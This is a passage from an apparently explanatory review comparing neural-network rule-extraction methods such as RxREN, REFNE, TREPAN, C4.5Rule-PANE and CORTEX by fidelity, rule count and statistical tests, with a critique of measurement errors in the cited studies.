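Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* recommends the Friedman test for comparing several classifiers across datasets. Applied here to fidelity alone, the test shows a significant difference between the methods. The statistic is about 42, far above the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. The average ranks are 1.0 for C4.5Rule-PANE, 2.3 for TREPAN, 3.5 for RxREN, 3.9 for RxNCM and 4.2 for REFNE.

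The gap between RxREN and REFNE is much less certain. For comparing two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the size of each difference into account. RxREN does better on 12 of the 15 datasets, but two of the three on which it does worse, forest and skin, show some of the largest differences. The *p*-value is about 0.1, so chance could explain RxREN's lead.

### Two related tests

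A year earlier, Vilone, Rizzo and Longo (2020) compared four extractors on six measures in *A comparative analysis of rule-based, model-agnostic methods for explainable artificial intelligence*. They reached the opposite conclusion and found that the measures could identify superior methods. C4.5Rule-PANE ranked highest, and REFNE again left cases uncovered.

No independent group appears to have repeated the 2021 comparison. The closest thing to a replication is *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025), which used Vilone's code for REFNE, RxREN, TREPAN and C4.5Rule-PANE. Longo took part in all three studies. The paper also introduces a competing extractor, CORTEX, which grows a decision tree that gives more weight to errors on rare classes.

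Kopanja and colleagues used eight smaller datasets, with 1,000 to 8,124 cases, and repeated each test 100 times. For networks with two hidden layers, their figures give these averages:

| Extractor | Average fidelity, 15 datasets (2021) | Average fidelity, 8 datasets (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| RxREN | 46% | 41% |
| REFNE | 39% | 31% |
| TREPAN | 70% | 73% |
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 87% | 90% |
| CORTEX | – | 90% |

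The order is the same as in 2021, but this time RxREN and REFNE each won on four datasets. REFNE again found no rules for one dataset, which describes mushrooms. If we divide REFNE's fidelity by its coverage, it beat RxREN on six of the other seven.

This test also helps with the question of RxREN's one-condition rules. Here its rules averaged between 1.1 and 10.8 conditions, depending on the dataset, and its fidelity was no better. On a credit dataset with two classes, it usually produced two rules, averaging 9.5 conditions, that matched the network on only 33% of cases, so reversing every answer would have improved the match.

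Kopanja and colleagues measured fidelity on the same test cases from which they extracted the rules, so the high scores for CORTEX and C4.5Rule-PANE probably overstate how well their rules would predict the network's answers to new cases. An ordinary decision tree, which they included as another baseline, reached 100% fidelity on all eight datasets in every run by memorising the network's answers to the test cases.

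TREPAN's rule counts look wrong here too. The averages lie between 1,505 and 1,530 on all eight datasets, with standard deviations of about 885, and they rise by two to six from each dataset to the next in the table. A counter that wasn't reset between runs would produce this pattern. The real rulesets would then have had about two to six rules, similar to many of the counts from 2021. Kopanja and colleagues rank TREPAN last for the number of rules, but the error probably caused that ranking.

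### Size, fidelity and readers

Vilone and Longo suspected that smaller rulesets score worse on the other measures. They rejected the idea after finding only moderate correlations, but Kopanja and colleagues later cited their study as evidence for this trade-off. The two surrogates fit the pattern, since C4.5Rule-PANE is more faithful than TREPAN and has far more rules. REFNE does not, since it produces some of the largest rulesets but has the lowest average fidelity.

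CORTEX averaged 26 rules per dataset, compared with 915 for C4.5Rule-PANE, and had the same average fidelity. This suggests that high fidelity may not require thousands of rules. C4.5Rule-PANE also has to fit the cases it invents, which may explain some of the difference in rule count.

There is little direct evidence about how the number and length of rules affect readers. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* cites an argument by Freitas that a ruleset with fewer rules is not necessarily easier to understand. An ordered ruleset, for instance, can be short because each rule has an unstated condition that none of the earlier ones applied. Freitas also notes that people differ in how many rules they will tolerate, and that some may reject a very simple model. Studies with human participants have mostly tested other things. Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors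 helped people predict a model's answers more precisely and with less effort. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, found that users trusted explanations of a whole model more than explanations of single answers, but that the whole-model explanations were less practical. In 2023, Vilone and Longo tested a questionnaire for judging explanations on six groups of people, using decision trees and structured arguments. Nine rules are clearly easier to read than 150,534, but these studies don't show whether nine rules with 18 conditions each are easier to follow than 50 rules with two conditions each.
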